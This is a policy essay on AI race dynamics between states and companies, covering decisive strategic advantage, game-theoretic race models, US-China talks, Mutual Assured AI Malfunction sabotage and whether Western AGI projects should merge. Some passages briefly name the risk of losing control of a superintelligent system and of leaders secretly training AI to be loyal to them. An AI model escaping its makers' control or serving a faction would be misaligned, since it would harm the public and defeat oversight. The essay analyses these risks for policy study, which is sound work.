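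Shulman and Armstrong argued first that an AI race might be winner-take-all. A country with slightly better drones gains little, because its rivals can still deter it with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a country that starts an intelligence explosion a few months early might soon be many generations of technology ahead. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI made research ten times faster, a four-year delay like the Soviet Union's would leave a country 40 years behind at the ordinary pace of progress. The leader might then be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. Shulman and Armstrong thought this would give states strong reasons to speed up AI research, perhaps through an "AI Manhattan Project", and to keep control of any system that could start an explosion.

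A second difference is the danger of an accident during development. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and calculated that this was extremely unlikely. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because developing it endangered everyone. Shulman and Armstrong expected those with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk to take the lead. This applies equally to companies and states.

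Their argument about verification holds up less well. Like Joy, they thought AI would need no rare materials or large specialised equipment, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers all over a country. For now, inspection is easier because the leading data centres are so large. The problem could return, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

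AGI agreements between states remain difficult to enforce. Other countries can punish a state for breaking a nuclear agreement after they discover the violation, but a state that had secretly started an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. A company is in a weaker position because it depends on its government for permits, contracts and the protection of its property, at least until its AI becomes powerful enough to end that dependence.

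Shulman and Armstrong wrote almost entirely about states. In a comment on their summary, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and gave IBM as an example.

### Decisive strategic advantage when leads are short

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought a project's chance of gaining one depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead might finish before anyone else started, but if it took decades, rivals would have time to catch up. This reasoning applies whether the leading project belongs to a state or a company.

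The leading companies' leads over one another are short. On Artificial Analysis's index, a model from OpenAI ranked first in January 2026 and one from Anthropic ranked first in September. But even a two-month lead would equal 20 months of ordinary research if AI made research ten times faster, and almost 17 years if it made research a hundred times faster. So short leads make a decisive advantage less likely, but they don't rule it out.

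The leader might also fail to keep its advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who think espionage would soon let rivals catch up. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a large lead in AI might make a country very rich without letting it dominate other nuclear powers.

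A government can also limit how far one company pulls ahead. Forethought suggests having outsiders oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, and requiring it to offer others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. A government could impose these rules on a company by law, but a rival state would have to agree to them. In this respect, a race between companies is less dangerous than the race between states that many early writers imagined, if a government actually makes such rules.

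Bostrom also argued for international collaboration, which he thought would reduce haste, leave more time for safety work and make it easier to share the benefits. He suggested that companies could promise in advance to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. In the race model, such a promise would lower enmity, since the losers would also gain from the winner's success.

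Forethought has since compared several ways of organising an AGI project: under the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition of countries. One model is Intelsat, a US-led international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. A project modelled on Intelsat would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project, which makes Intelsat a better model than the Manhattan Project for a technology that companies sell. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, though no government has adopted it.

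### Companies that ask for a slower pace

By September 2026 some company leaders were asking for restraint. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

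Leaders can sincerely want a slower race and still keep racing. In the no-information case with five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and a safety level of 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If all five chose complete safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.2, five times as much. But a team that chose complete safety while the others stayed at 0.2 would win only about one race in 16,000. And if all five promised complete safety and four kept the promise, the fifth could raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.36 by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.6.

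The same problem affects Amodei's waiting period. A company with a two-month lead could lose all of it by waiting 90 days alone, but if every company waited that long, their order would stay the same. The companies could privately agree to wait, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and each company would still need to know that the others were keeping their word. A law requiring the wait would avoid both difficulties for American companies if the government enforced it properly.

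Regulation could slow the race between companies, but it would do less about competition with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The race between states therefore still matters even though companies are developing AGI, because fear of a foreign rival is an argument against regulating those companies.

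Companies can also call for restraint publicly without slowing their own work, and a company in the lead may like rules that make it harder for others to catch up. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence of restraint, because they delayed its own work. They don't fit the model well, since a team in the model chooses its safety level once and learns nothing during training that could make it stop. Real developers get warnings, and they may pause in response even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

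### Talks between the United States and China

After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

Neither measure limits what anyone may develop, so they fall far short of the collaboration Bostrom wanted, but they could still be a useful beginning. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles nine years later, in 1972, but an AI race may not leave that much time to agree on limits.

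Joint research on safety would be easier to agree on than a limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that joint research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because neither country would have to stop its own work. The research would make whoever deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to do it safely. A limit would also need verification, and an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, points out that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

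### Katzke and Futerman's case against racing

Three recent works disagree about whether the United States should concentrate its AI development in a central project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a race by accepting the assumptions of those who favour one. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They then identify three dangers that follow from those assumptions:

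- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to develop safeguards.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so a project meant to defend democracy might end it.

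If rivals can steal an AGI project's research, they can keep up and the project gains no lasting lead, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. The table shows one state's payoff in their example:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
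|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did. The version here matches the paper's text. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite unreliable verification would be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back.

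Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, with a result just as bad for America. A state that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead, even though it is risking human extinction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

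The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its optimism about verification. Katzke and Futerman cite research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology is not widely used in the economy. They admit that AI in general fails both tests, but think a superintelligence project would pass them. That might be true of a secret government project. But companies develop their most capable models for sale, and the same model can write software for a bank and help design its own successor. An inspector at one of their data centres might see only an ordinary commercial training run.

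This objection doesn't affect the danger of losing control, which exists no matter who builds the system. The danger of concentrated power also applies to a company, whose executives are not elected. But the conclusion that cooperation is achievable depends heavily on the racers being states with separate, recognisable projects.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also oppose a government crash programme, but they expect threats to work better than promises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubt that states would honour a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities it would ban. They also think China would not stay passive while the United States gathered its chips and researchers at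 a desert site. Satellites would easily spot the site, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese citizens.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying, which at most AI companies would require only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. They could then secretly interfere with training so that the finished model disappointed its developers. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the worst case use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that putting the data centres underground would not solve the problem, since construction would take three to five times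 as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

The argument requires states to carry out the sabotage, but a company can own the target. The paper describes corporations as already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The lead taken by private companies therefore doesn't weaken the argument much, and may strengthen it, because a commercial data centre is probably easier to attack than a military base.

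The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails for a more basic reason, because a state may not know when to act. A nuclear launch is usually unmistakable, but a training run that could lead to superintelligence may look like one that will produce a better shopping assistant. A state that attacks too early risks a war over a harmless product, and one that waits for proof may act too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine that either the United States or China would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity, and reports disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. It adds that a state might take the risk if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun.

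Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI systems could do some of the checking and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect company and military secrets. This would help if it worked, but they call the idea speculative. Until something like it exists, fear of sabotage might make governments more cautious, but that fear seems unreliable as a safeguard.

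### One Western project or several

Forethought considers whether the West should merge its AGI projects into one. In the no-information case of the race model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by enmity (e), so a merger can raise the risk if it increases enmity enough to outweigh the reduction in teams. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing with μ = 1 and e = 0.3. Each chooses a safety level of about 0.67. If the American companies merge and the race becomes a national contest with e = 1, the two remaining teams each choose only 0.5, which makes a disaster more likely.

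Forethought reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion without the model. A merged project could combine all the American companies' compute and gain a longer lead over China, which would give it more time to pause when its AI became dangerous. But it might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects and working faster. Leaders who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. The effect on security is just as hard to judge, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government but would be a more tempting target for spies.

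Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have a reason to sell their best models widely and the expertise to notice each other's misconduct. A single project with close ties to the president would have no rivals to push it to sell its models or to notice its misconduct. Its leaders might keep the best AI for themselves, or secretly train it to be loyal to them, which would make a coup easier. Congress could require the project to share its models and accept outside oversight, but nobody has explained what would make a very powerful project keep obeying those rules.

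They also reject the idea that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI would earn more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. Rising costs can therefore reduce the number of developers and still leave more than one.

Hadshar and Davidson's judgement depends on governments being able to regulate a race between several companies, and they list this assumption among the ways they could be wrong. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who thought that risk was much higher would worry more about the race and might accept a greater concentration of power to end it.

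The events of 2026 support the worry about regulation. The White House Accord is voluntary, and Congress has not given any agency the power to approve training runs. Forethought suggests that, if there are several projects, any attempt to train a much more capable AI could require a central body's approval. Such a body could slow all the American companies at once without merging them, but it doesn't exist yet.
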